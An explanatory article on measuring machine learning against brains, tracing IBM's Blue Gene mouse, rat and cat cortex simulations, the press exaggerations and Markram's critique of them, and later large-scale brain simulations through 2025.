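# Machine learning, biological learning and what brain simulations on supercomputers show

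## What is compared when machines are measured against brains

Machine learning is a branch of computing in which a program improves at a task by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn more reward. Biological learning is the lasting change that experience makes in an animal, above all in the connections between its nerve cells. Researchers have long wanted to compare the two on one scale. One way to try is to build a computer model of brain tissue, measure how much computing it takes, and estimate when computers will be powerful enough to run a model the size of a human brain. Such models date back to at least 1956, when a team at IBM simulated 512 nerve cells (Modha, 2007, *FAQs and Summary*).

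By February 2007, Dharmendra Modha and two colleagues at IBM had run a far larger model on a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. It had 8 million nerve cells with about 6,300 connections each, roughly the size of one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, the layered sheet that covers a mammal's brain. The computer took ten seconds to simulate one second of activity, as Modha (2007) reported in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*.

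One argument holds that if a supercomputer can already run half a mouse's cortex at a tenth of real speed, a machine learner of human size only requires more hardware. The blog post *Researchers Create a Virtual Mouse Brain* (2007) makes nearly all of this argument. It predicts that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, should deliver enough processing power in about 20 years, and that software, though harder to predict, will plausibly keep pace. It concludes that there will be artificially intelligent computers with the complexity and power of a human brain "in a couple of decades or so". Four years later, Fischetti (2011) wrote in the *Scientific American* article *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* that IBM had completely simulated the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat, and hoped to have enough processors to rival the human cortex by 2019.

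News reports exaggerated how much of the brain IBM had modelled. IBM described the model as one hemisphere of the cortex. Christensen described it as half the brain in *Computers Simulate 50 Percent of a Mouse Brain*, and the BBC's headline, which Modha (2007) collected in *Recent News Coverage of our CoSyNe 2007 paper*, was "Mouse brain simulated on computer".

### Neurons, synapses and artificial networks

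A neuron is a nerve cell that emits a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when enough signals from other neurons arrive close together. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences the next. Signals cross a synapse in only one direction. Spikes from an excitatory neuron make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and spikes from an inhibitory neuron make it less likely to. IBM's models had four excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one. The firing rate, the number of spikes per second, is measured in hertz and varies widely. Some sensory neurons in the fruit fly fire once or twice a second without a stimulus, while others exceed 200 hertz in response to one, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole nervous systems.

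Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Plasticity is lasting change in the strength or pattern of synapses, and most neuroscientists consider it the main physical basis of learning. IBM's models included one form, spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In the textbook version, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron tends to fire just before the receiving one, and weakens when it tends to fire just after.

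An artificial neural network is loosely modelled on this arrangement. Its units are short calculations, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that plays roughly the part of a synapse's strength. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. For example, a unit that receives 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights 0.8 and −0.4 passes on 0.6. If the right answer was 1, the training program raises both weights slightly, with a bigger increase for the weight on the larger input. The new weights might be 0.84 and −0.38, which give 0.65. Training repeats such corrections a vast number of times. Large networks have many layers of units between input and output, and a weight deep inside affects the answer only through the units that come after it. Backpropagation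 computes how much each connection contributed to the error, so that the program can adjust its weight.

Once training ends, developers usually fix the network's weights, so later inputs and mistakes don't change them, whereas an animal's synapses keep changing while it acts. Units in most artificial networks also pass on numbers instead of spiking. On the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate models for biological detail, a typical artificial network ranks lowest for both variety of cell types and time, because it has only one cell type and doesn't represent time.

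### Operations per second and total operations

Computing is measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second, while total FLOP is the number a job requires. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A computer a thousand times slower would take about two years and nine months to do the same job.

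IBM's team described the size of machine needed to keep up with living tissue as a rate of computation and an amount of memory. Machine-learning models are usually measured by training compute, which is the total number of operations used in training. Converting a rate to a total requires knowing how long the machine runs. Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, so whatever number of operations per second one assigns to a human brain, a twenty-year-old's brain has done about 630 million times that many. Hardware a thousand times faster would reach the same total in about a week, though it might not have learned as much.

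In a simulation, the two quantities are linked by the slowdown, which is the number of seconds of computing needed to model one second of brain activity. IBM's mouse-sized simulation had a slowdown of 10. At that speed, simulating the first year of an animal that learns from experience would take ten years.

### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies a distinction from computer science to brains. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of description. For instance, a program that emulates an old computer copies the bits in the computer's memory and how they change, but ignores the voltages in its circuits.

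Their strict version is mathematical. Describe a system by a state x that changes step by step under a rule f, given inputs I, and that produces outputs O by a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because the states of both systems change by the same rule, not just because of how G computes outputs from them.

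Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that this definition is hard to apply to brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, so no model could meet the strict definition for long. They suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model will still diverge from the original, but only in ways that the original itself might have behaved.

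Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model, a network trained on text, that has learned from one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, however, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, while an emulation would draw on the same memory trace as the writer's brain or report that there was none. The model would do this because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

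They also list seven scales that separate simulations from emulations in practice: wiring accuracy, the share of the animal's neurons included, the number of cell types, the amount of plasticity, the detail of each neuron, time resolution, and the treatment of neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. A model with random wiring, one cell type and fixed synapses is at the "pure simulation" end. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons. A model can meet their minimum for an emulation and still be a poor one, because faithfulness depends on how well its predictions fit the living animal.

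### The sizes of brains

Most of these comparisons are based on the counts in the table. The worm and fly counts come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The mammal counts are those IBM's group used, and they cover only the cortex.

| Animal | Part counted | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | whole nervous system | 300 | about 5,000 |
| Fruit fly | brain | about 140,000 | over 50 million |
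| Mouse | cortex | 16 million | 128 billion |
| Rat | cortex | 55 million | 442 billion |
| Cat | cortex | 763 million | 6.1 trillion |
| Human | cortex | 20 to 22 billion | about 200 trillion |

A whole mammalian brain has several times as many neurons as its cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues equate a million neurons with about 1% of the mouse brain, which implies roughly 100 million neurons in the whole brain, compared with 16 million in the cortex. The usual estimate for the whole human brain is about 86 billion neurons, most of them in the cerebellum. Fischetti gave the human brain a total of 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses, but those are IBM's figures for the cortex.

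The comparison also depends on whether one scales by neurons or by synapses. The worm has about 17 synapses per neuron, the fly about 360, and the mouse's cortex 8,000. The mouse's cortex has about 110 times as many neurons as the fly, but more than 2,500 times as many synapses. Neurons also differ between animals, and only a few of the worm's are thought to spike. Size is a loose guide to ability, since the worm can find food, sleep, and learn which smells go with food using only 300 neurons.

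### Four ways to match a brain

When someone claims that a machine matches a brain, or soon will, the claim can mean at least four things.

The claim that a machine matches the brain can mean that its hardware can do as much computing per second, given some conversion between spikes and arithmetic operations. A machine can meet this standard whatever program it runs, even a weather forecast. Modha made such an estimate in 2007. Human cortex has about 400 times as many neurons as IBM's rat-sized model, which ran on a machine of 92 trillion FLOP/s with 8 terabytes of memory. By what he called naïve extrapolation, a human-sized model would need at least 36.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 3.2 petabytes. He claimed only scale for the rat-sized model, and answered "No" to the question of whether it was a rat brain.

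Matching a brain can mean having the same internal workings, which is called emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom define levels of success for emulation. At one of the lower levels, the model only has to produce activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep.

The claim can also concern learning. One test is to give a machine the sights, sounds and corrections of a child's first years and see whether it ends up able to do what the child can do. This tests sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Sandberg and Bostrom require something similar at a higher level, where an emulation must show the full learning capacity of its species.

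Matching a brain can also mean reaching the same final skill, regardless of the mechanism or the length of training. An emulation that could do every task in some normally human job ranks near the top of the same scale. But a machine that resembles a brain in no other way could also do those tasks, after training on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

A complete enough emulation of a brain would presumably learn as well as the brain and be as skilled. Otherwise, a machine can easily match a brain in processing rate, workings, learning or skill without matching it in the others. A chess program beats every human player but works nothing like a human brain, and a supercomputer with the brain's processing rate has no skills without a suitable program.

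### From a simulation to a date

Brains are appealing as a yardstick partly because they seem to show how far there is left to go. Sandberg and Bostrom remarked in 2008 that artificial intelligence had no clear measure of how far off success was, whereas the scanning, storage and computation needed for brain emulation could be quantified. They estimated those requirements at each level of detail, projected the growth of scanning and computing, and worked out the earliest time at which sufficient resources would be available at a given price. Their result depended on stated assumptions, including that brain activity is computable, that fine detail stops mattering below some scale, and that a model can leave out most of the body.

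IBM's own forecast was narrower and covered only simulation. In 2009 the group was running more detailed models in finer time steps, and Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, wrote that a near real-time simulation at human scale might become possible in 2019, on a machine with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 4 petabytes of memory. Predicting when a machine will learn as people do takes more steps, most of which people who make the argument leave unstated. The full argument runs roughly as follows.

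1. A model with as many neurons and synapses as half a mouse's cortex does what that half-cortex does, only ten times more slowly.
2. The cost of such a model grows in proportion to its size, so a human-sized one needs a known multiple of the hardware.
3. Computers will keep improving at their past rate, which puts a date on that multiple.
4. The computing that the model needs is a fair measure of the computing that the brain does, and of what any machine would need to equal it.
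5. Hardware is the bottleneck. The wiring, the cellular detail, the body and the software will be ready when the machine is, or soon after.
6. A model with the brain's size and speed will learn as the brain does, and turn similar experience into similar knowledge.
7. Machines will not reach human skill by some other route at a very different time.

Machine learning will reach human scale at about the time a computer can run a model the size of a human brain at full speed.

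## IBM's Blue Gene simulations of mouse, rat and cat cortex

IBM simulated a network the size of half a mouse's cortex. Whether that network did what the real half-cortex does depends on what the computers were calculating. Modha's group ran its models on a simulator called C2, which it enlarged and refined between 2006 and 2009. C2 spread a model's neurons and synapses over thousands of processors, each with its own share of the memory.

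### One time step in C2

In the mouse and rat models, time advanced in steps of one millisecond. According to the outline that Modha published in November 2007 and the group's papers, one step went roughly like this:

1. Each processor updated the electrical state of every neuron it held, whether or not a signal had reached that neuron.
2. If a neuron fired, C2 generated an event for every synapse attached to it, on both the input side and the output side.
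3. The processors exchanged messages about spikes that had targets on other processors.
4. Each spike waited for a set number of milliseconds. This stood for the time a real spike takes to travel along the axon, the neuron's output fibre.
5. When the wait was over, the synapse updated its own state and made the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire.

The waits lasted between 1 and 20 milliseconds. To exchange messages, all the processors synchronised once per step and then sent their spikes in bundles. In *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, Helias, Kunkel and colleagues (2012), who work on a similar simulator called NEST, describe this exchange as well documented. But they point out that IBM hadn't released C2 or its source code, and that the IBM group's papers left out details needed to rebuild it.

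C2 therefore updates each neuron every millisecond, but updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. In a rat-sized network whose neurons fire once a second, each synapse has two events per second, one when the sending neuron fires and one when the receiving neuron does. By Modha's count, that makes 896 billion synaptic updates per modelled second. Updating every synapse every millisecond would take 448 trillion. The neurons need only 55 billion updates because there are far fewer neurons than synapses.

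### The model neuron

IBM used point neurons, which treat a whole cell as one electrical unit with no branches. The equations imitate the rise and fall of a neuron's voltage without modelling the ion channels that cause it. The group's 2007 papers cite a model that Eugene Izhikevich, Joseph Gally and Gerald Edelman published in 2004. In its usual form, the neuron has two equations and a reset rule:

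v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

If v reaches 30, set v to c and add d to u.

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, v′ is its change per millisecond, and I is the input from the synapses. The quantity u changes more slowly and pulls the voltage back down after activity. The constants a, b, c and d determine what kind of cell the equations imitate. Typical values for an excitatory neuron are 0.02, 0.2, −65 and 8.

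Suppose such a neuron has a voltage of −65 and a u of −13, and receives a steady input of 10. The first equation gives a change of 7, so the voltage after one millisecond is −58. The next three steps take it to about −50, −38 and −7. In the fifth step it passes 30. The program then records a spike, resets the voltage to −65 and raises u by 8, which delays the next spike. Each step takes about a dozen additions and multiplications.

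Izhikevich and his colleagues had run 100,000 of these neurons on a single 1 GHz Pentium processor, with time steps of half a millisecond. One second of activity took 60 seconds to compute, according to the lecture notes *Lecture 11* (2011). IBM's first mouse run had 80 times as many neurons, which were about as simple. The advance was mostly in fitting so many neurons and their synapses onto one machine.

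### Memory and synaptic events

Memory limited the size of the simulations. The mouse run had 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each, or 50.4 billion synapses, in 1 terabyte of memory, which is about 20 bytes per synapse. The rat run had 18 bytes per synapse, and the largest model of 2009 had 16. That is enough to store each synapse's strength, destination, delay and the time of its last event, but not much more.

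The simulation had only 6,300 synapses per neuron, probably because the mouse's full 8,000 would have needed 1.28 terabytes of memory at 20 bytes per synapse.

At an average firing rate of 1 hertz, the mouse model's synapses receive 50.4 billion spikes per modelled second. C2 updates each synapse when a spike arrives and also when the receiving neuron fires, so it must make about 101 billion synaptic updates, plus 8 billion neuron updates. The computer took ten seconds to do this, so it made about 10 billion synaptic updates per second, or 2.5 million on each processor.

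This was far less arithmetic than the machine could do. The blog post *Supercomputer Simulates Half a Mouse Brain* (2007) gave its speed as 11 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed it could do 110 trillion operations in ten seconds, or more than 1,000 for each synaptic update. Helias and colleagues say spike-timing plasticity needs only a few extra operations each time a spike triggers it. Much of the machine's arithmetic capacity probably went unused while processors fetched data and waited for messages. Helias and colleagues explain that supercomputer designers mainly try to maximise arithmetic speed, whereas network simulations need a lot of memory and fast access to it. The computer's speed is therefore a poor measure of how much arithmetic the model needed, and an even poorer measure of how much a mouse brain would need.

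### The runs from 2006 to 2009

The table combines figures from the group's papers with a summary Modha published in November 2009. The slowdowns assume an average firing rate of 1 hertz, except for the 2009 model at 1% of human scale, for which Modha gave only a range.

| Model | Blue Gene machine | Memory | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half mouse cortex, December 2006 | L, 4,096 processors | 1 TB | 8 million | 50 billion | 1 ms | 10 |
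| Whole mouse cortex, February 2007 | L, 8,192 processors | 4 TB | 16.4 million | 131 billion | 1 ms | 7 |
| Same neurons, twice the synapses, February 2007 | L, 16,384 processors | 8 TB | 16.4 million | 262 billion | 1 ms | 11 |
| Rat cortex, April 2007 | L, 32,768 processors | 8 TB | 55 million | 442 billion | 1 ms | 9 |
| 1% of human cortex, March 2009 | P, 32,768 processors | 32 TB | 200 million | 2 trillion | 0.1 ms | 100 to 1,000 |
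| Cat scale, November 2009 | P, 147,456 processors | 144 TB | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 0.1 ms | 643 |

*The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes two models that each filled the machine's memory. The cat-scale model in the table took its wiring statistics from measurements of cat cortex. The other had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, with random connections based on simpler probabilities, and its slowdown was 83.

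Both of these slowdowns are "per hertz of average firing rate". Synapses need computation only when spikes arrive, so a busier network takes longer to simulate, and IBM's group divided the measured slowdown by the average firing rate. In the whole mouse cortex run reported in *Scaling, Stability, and Synchronization in Mouse-sized (and Larger) Cortical Simulations* (Ananthanarayanan and Modha, 2007), the computer took 168 seconds to simulate 5 seconds, a slowdown of 34. The neurons fired 4.95 times a second on average, and 34 divided by 4.95 is about 7, the figure in the table.

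For the cat-scale model, a slowdown of 643 per hertz means that simulating one second of activity at 1 hertz would take nearly 11 minutes. At 5 hertz it would take about 54 minutes if the time grew in proportion to the firing rate. The relationship is only approximately proportional, because C2 updates every neuron at every step, however rarely it fires. Dividing a slowdown measured at 5 hertz by five therefore somewhat underestimates the time needed to simulate a quiet network.

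Simulating plasticity, the changes in the synapses, also took a lot of computing time. When Ananthanarayanan and Modha switched off the spike-timing learning rule and kept everything else the same, the run time fell by more than half, from 168 seconds to 75.

IBM's figures for the same run sometimes differ. Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, gives the rat model 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses. His 2009 summary gives it 56 million and 448 billion in one place, and 58 million and 461 billion in another. The summary also gives the cat-scale model 8.61 trillion synapses, while the paper gives 8.87 trillion. These differences are a few per cent and hardly matter.

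The differences in reported speed are larger. In his summary, Modha described the cat-scale simulation as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, but also said that a model at 4.5% of human scale had run at 1/83 of real time. The second statement matches the model with 900 million neurons, which is 4.5% of the roughly 20 billion in human cortex, but it leaves out the words "per hertz". In the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory's announcement, *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, Vu (2009) called the same work the first "near real-time" simulation at this scale.

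### What the networks did

None of these models copied the wiring of an actual animal. To model the whole mouse cortex, Ananthanarayanan and Modha made 32,768 groups of 500 neurons. Each group connected to 100 other groups chosen at random, and each neuron made 80 synapses in each of those groups, for a total of 8,000. They wrote that they did not intend this structure to capture the detailed anatomy of a mouse's brain.

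Keeping such a network active was hard. The activity sometimes died away and sometimes grew into an avalanche, in which a large share of the neurons fired almost at once. The researchers found settings between these extremes at which firing continued steadily. The result depended mainly on the maximum strength the learning rule allowed a synapse to reach and on how often the researchers stimulated the neurons from outside. With too little stimulation, raising the maximum strength took the network straight from silence to avalanche.

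In the steady run, the researchers stimulated every neuron four times a second, strongly enough to make it fire, and the neurons fired 4.95 times a second. In the version with twice as many synapses, the neurons received five stimuli a second and fired five times a second. If each stimulus produced one spike, outside stimulation accounts for most of the firing in the first network and all of it in the second. The simulation still had to calculate where those spikes went and how they changed the synapses, but it was far from reproducing a brain that sustains its own activity.

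The 2009 models included more biology. They had a model of the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex, and four kinds of synaptic channel with different timing. The more detailed model used a statistical map of cat cortex to set how much each type of cell connected to the others. When the team stimulated it, activity spread through the layers in a pattern that Modha called remarkably similar to the one seen in experiments on real brains. The simulated cortex also alternated between active and quiet periods, as real cortex does in sleep, and produced rhythms in the alpha band (8 to 12 hertz) and the gamma band (above 30 hertz).

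These results are evidence that the model reproduced some of the large-scale behaviour of cortex. They are weaker evidence that it processed information the way a cat does, because even networks of simple neurons can produce waves and rhythms. IBM had not yet divided the model's cortex into specialised areas, such as those for vision and movement, or added the long-range connections between them.

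The synapses changed when spikes passed through them, but the researchers didn't give the network a task to learn in any run, or test whether it could do anything new afterwards. One demonstration film showed activity spreading from a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo, and Modha warned that the simulator was not learning the logo. He also wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese", and that the cat-scale one does not chase the rat. He thought neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a system that thinks, and hoped the simulator would help researchers find out.

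### Errors in the press

Some reports of the 2007 mouse simulation understated its number of neurons by a factor of a thousand. TechPowerUp's *BlueGene Simulates half a mouse brain* (2007), which credited BBC News, put the model at 8,000 neurons and a real mouse brain at 16,000. *Supercomputer Simulates Half a Mouse Brain*, which also relied on the BBC, put the model at 8,000 neurons but half a real brain at eight million, and concluded that IBM had simulated a scaled-down mouse. The BBC seems to have corrected the mistake later, since a copy of its text from October 2007, *Mouse brain simulated on computer* (2007), gives the model 8,000,000 neurons.

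The smaller number, 8,000 neurons, can't be right. With 6,300 synapses per neuron, the network would have 50 million synapses and need about 1 gigabyte of memory, which would fit on four of the machine's 4,096 processors. IBM's Modha made a similar mistake in November 2007, when he wrote that the 8-million-neuron model had "50 million synapses", which would be about six per neuron.

The phrase "half a mouse brain" overstated the model's size, since the model had only about 8% as many neurons as a whole mouse brain. Some writers also took the phrase to mean the model worked like half a brain. The futurist Cascio (2007), in *The Early Signs of the Long Tomorrow*, called it "a functional half of a mouse brain", although he warned that the brain's structure might matter more than the number of connections.

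TechPowerUp reported that the work had shown characteristics of thought patterns seen in real mouse brains. IBM's researchers had made a weaker claim, and about different simulations. Their report, quoted in KurzweilAI's *Mouse cortex simulated on supercomputer* (2007), described neurons forming groups and firing in sometimes synchronised patterns in "other (smaller) models". The BBC's account, partly reproduced in the blog post *Simulated Mouse Brains* (2007), distinguished these tests from the mouse simulation and added that the model lacked the structures of a real mouse's brain.

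CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) extended the exaggeration to cats by reporting that IBM had replicated the cerebral cortex of an average house cat.

### Markram's attack on the cat-scale claim

The strongest public objection came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne who led the Blue Brain project. That project was building a far more detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, also on an IBM Blue Gene. Within days of the announcement in November 2009, Markram wrote an open letter to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer. He called the claim a scam and a hoax, and Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation as “Shameful and Unethical” Hoax* (2009) quoted his charge of "mass deception of the public".

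KurzweilAI's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) reported the letter's complaint about biology. Markram wrote that IBM had used point neurons, with no branches, no detailed ion channels and trivial synapses, and that these were "missing 99.999% of the brain". He thought the model less complex than an ant's brain. His description of the neurons is accurate, and IBM had described them similarly. The percentage is rhetoric, since nobody can measure what fraction of a brain an equation contains. Markram's objection also matters only if the missing detail affects what a brain can do, which neither he nor Modha had shown.

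Markram also dismissed the computing. According to Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, he thought it no big deal to simulate a billion interacting points on a large enough computer. In the copy of the letter posted by jbenet (2012), he also claims that existing simulators, including NEST, could immediately do the same. He was probably wrong about this, because Helias and colleagues, who work on NEST, had to redesign how it used memory before it could handle 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses, a result they reported three years after the letter. IBM's paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, which recognizes achievements in supercomputing, for this kind of performance.

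Modha had already conceded much of the biological point. Before the announcement he said that the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function", and described it as a scientific instrument. Two years earlier he had written that biophysical realism was not the focus of the work, and that any simulation is a kind of cartoon based on assumptions. He and Markram disagreed about which details a useful simulation needs, and about whether "cat-scale" fairly described a model that matched a cat's cortex only in its numbers of neurons and synapses. Modha used the term carefully in his own explanations, but the Berkeley announcement, which described a system that "simulates and emulates the brain's abilities", was easier to misread.

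IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) concluded that the quarrel had called the legitimacy of all brain simulation into question. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung criticised both IBM's project and Markram's because neither had a clear test of success. In a 2009 lecture, Markram had promised a simulated human brain within ten years, but more detailed neurons would not by themselves show that he had built one. Seung's objection seems the most serious because it applies at any level of detail. Without a test of what the model should be able to do, nobody can show that a bigger or more realistic simulation is better.

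### Izhikevich's human-sized run

On 27 October 2005, before IBM's mouse simulation, Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a model with 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and almost a quadrillion (10¹⁵) synapses. The model represented a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and parts of the thalamus. The blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes his description of the run, which produced alpha and gamma rhythms and clusters of neurons that switched between active and quiet states. The simulation took 50 days on a cluster of only 27 processors, making it about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

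Izhikevich could not have simulated a quadrillion synapses with IBM's method, which uses 16 bytes of memory per synapse and would have needed 16,000 terabytes. His cluster must have had only a tiny fraction of that. A related project listed in Grantome, a database of research grants, used a cluster of 30 nodes with 2 gigabytes each, enough for fewer than 4 billion synapses.

Izhikevich avoided the problem by not storing the synapses. His program generated the connections again at every time step and discarded them after use. This works if a fixed rule determines the wiring. A random-number generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same sequence, so a program can work out a neuron's 10,000 targets whenever it needs them and get the same list each time. Regenerating the connections saves memory but takes more computing time.

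It also rules out ordinary learning, because a synapse that experience has strengthened differs from the one that the rule would produce, and the program would have to store that difference. Acamedia's *large brain simulations* confirms that the human-sized model had the same anatomy as a smaller one but no plasticity. The smaller model had synapses that changed with experience. Izhikevich and Edelman later published it in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (2008), with one million neurons and almost half a billion synapses.

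## Brain simulations since 2009 and what limits their size and speed

Izhikevich ran a human-sized network on 27 processors by leaving out learning and letting the run take 50 days. Later groups have made similar compromises. Some of their networks have had more neurons than a human brain, and others have had far more detailed neurons than IBM's, but nobody has yet run a human-sized network of detailed, learning cells at close to the speed of a real brain.

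IBM set the record for the number of neurons in 2012. Its Compass program ran 530 billion model neurons with 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer in California. That is about six times as many neurons as in a human brain, but they were modeled on the neurons of a chip IBM was designing, later named TrueNorth. Each core of the chip had 256 neurons and 256 input lines, and each synapse was a single bit that recorded whether a line connected to a neuron. A neuron could therefore have at most 256 synapses, compared with thousands in real cortex. IBM said that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain.

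In 2013 a Japanese and German team used NEST, the simulator that Helias and colleagues work on, to simulate 1.73 billion point neurons randomly connected by 10.4 trillion synapses. Japan's K computer took about 40 minutes to simulate one second of the network's activity.

Three newer projects have used much faster machines. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with as many neurons as a human brain. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a detailed model of a mouse's cortex, summarised in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of NEST adapted to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train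 most machine-learning models.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Detail per neuron | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | point neuron, one-bit synapses | Sequoia, 1.57 million cores | 1,542 |
| NEST, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point neuron, some synapses learn | K computer, 82,944 processors | about 2,400 |
| Human-scale model, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point neuron, no learning | 14,012 GPUs | 65 at 7 Hz, 119 at 30 Hz |
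| Mouse cortex, 2025 | about 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments, no learning | Fugaku, 158,976 nodes | at most 32 |
| NEST GPU, macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | point neuron | 32 GPUs | about 15 |
| NEST GPU, largest real run, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | point neuron, no learning | 1,024 GPUs | shown only in a graph |
| NEST GPU, projection for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | point neuron | whole machine | not run |

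Unlike IBM's "per hertz" figures, the slowdowns in the table are not divided by firing rate. Dividing the human-scale model's slowdowns this way would give 9 for the quietest run and 4 for the busiest, so the busiest run would look faster although it was slower.

### A network with 86 billion neurons

Lu and colleagues, who are mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, based their model on scans of one author's brain. They divided the brain into nearly 24,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a second type of scan, which traces bundles of nerve fibres, to set the probability that neurons in one block would connect to neurons in another. The model had 86 billion neurons, with 16.3 billion in the cortex and 69 billion, or four-fifths, in the cerebellum. The cerebellum had the simplest wiring, with random connections between the neurons within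 each block.

The model has far fewer synapses than a human brain. Neurons in its cortex received an average of 1,000 inputs each, and those in its cerebellum 100. Multiplying these averages by the numbers of neurons gives about 24 trillion synapses, half the published 47.8 trillion. The group may have counted each connection twice because each acts through two kinds of receptor, one fast and one slow. Even the published figure is about a quarter of the 200 trillion synapses that IBM assigned to the human cortex alone.

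In a preprint of the same work, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) said that limits on communication and memory access had prevented them from reaching biological scale and precision. They also acknowledged that the fibre scans do not show which way signals travel, and that the model leaves out both the time a spike takes to arrive and the changes in synapses that underlie learning. They considered leaving out the synaptic changes the more important omission.

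They tested the model against functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. With the volunteer at rest, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had continually adjusted the model's synaptic strengths to make the two signals agree. They made these adjustments on a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then drew the large network's synaptic strengths from the same statistical distributions.

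A second test was harder. The volunteer looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were, over 30 trials. The researchers fitted the model only to the signals from his primary visual cortex, fed that activity in, and let it spread. The average correlation over the whole brain fell to 0.52. They also trained a simple statistical formula to predict his ratings from his real brain activity, then applied it to the simulated activity. The resulting scores correlated at 0.575 with his actual ratings. So activity spread through the model in a somewhat lifelike way, but the model had not learned to judge pictures and was receiving a signal from a brain that was already judging them.

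### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The 2025 mouse model has far fewer neurons, but each is much closer to a real cell. It is a multi-compartment model, which divides a neuron's branches into many short electrical segments. GeekWire quotes Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, one of the project's leaders, as saying that each neuron has hundreds of them. In a typical model of this kind, the voltage Vᵢ of a segment in the middle of a branch follows an equation such as

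C dVᵢ/dt = g(Vᵢ₋₁ − Vᵢ) + g(Vᵢ₊₁ − Vᵢ) + I_channels + I_synapses.

Here C is the segment's capacity to store charge, and g measures how easily current flows between neighbouring segments. The first two terms are the currents from the segments on either side. The last two are the currents through the ion channels in the segment's membrane and through the synapses on it. The ion channels need their own equations because they open and close as the voltage changes.

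A point neuron adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. In a neuron with compartments, a signal that arrives at the tip of a branch reaches the cell body later and weaker than one that arrives close by, and two signals on the same branch can affect each other. The computer has to calculate these effects for every compartment. If each of the 9 million neurons has 300 compartments, the model has 2.7 billion. Even with IBM's coarse time step of one millisecond, the computer would make 2.7 trillion compartment updates per modelled second, about 340 times the number of neuron updates in IBM's first mouse run. Detailed models usually need shorter steps because ion channels can change within a fraction of a millisecond, so the real ratio is probably higher.

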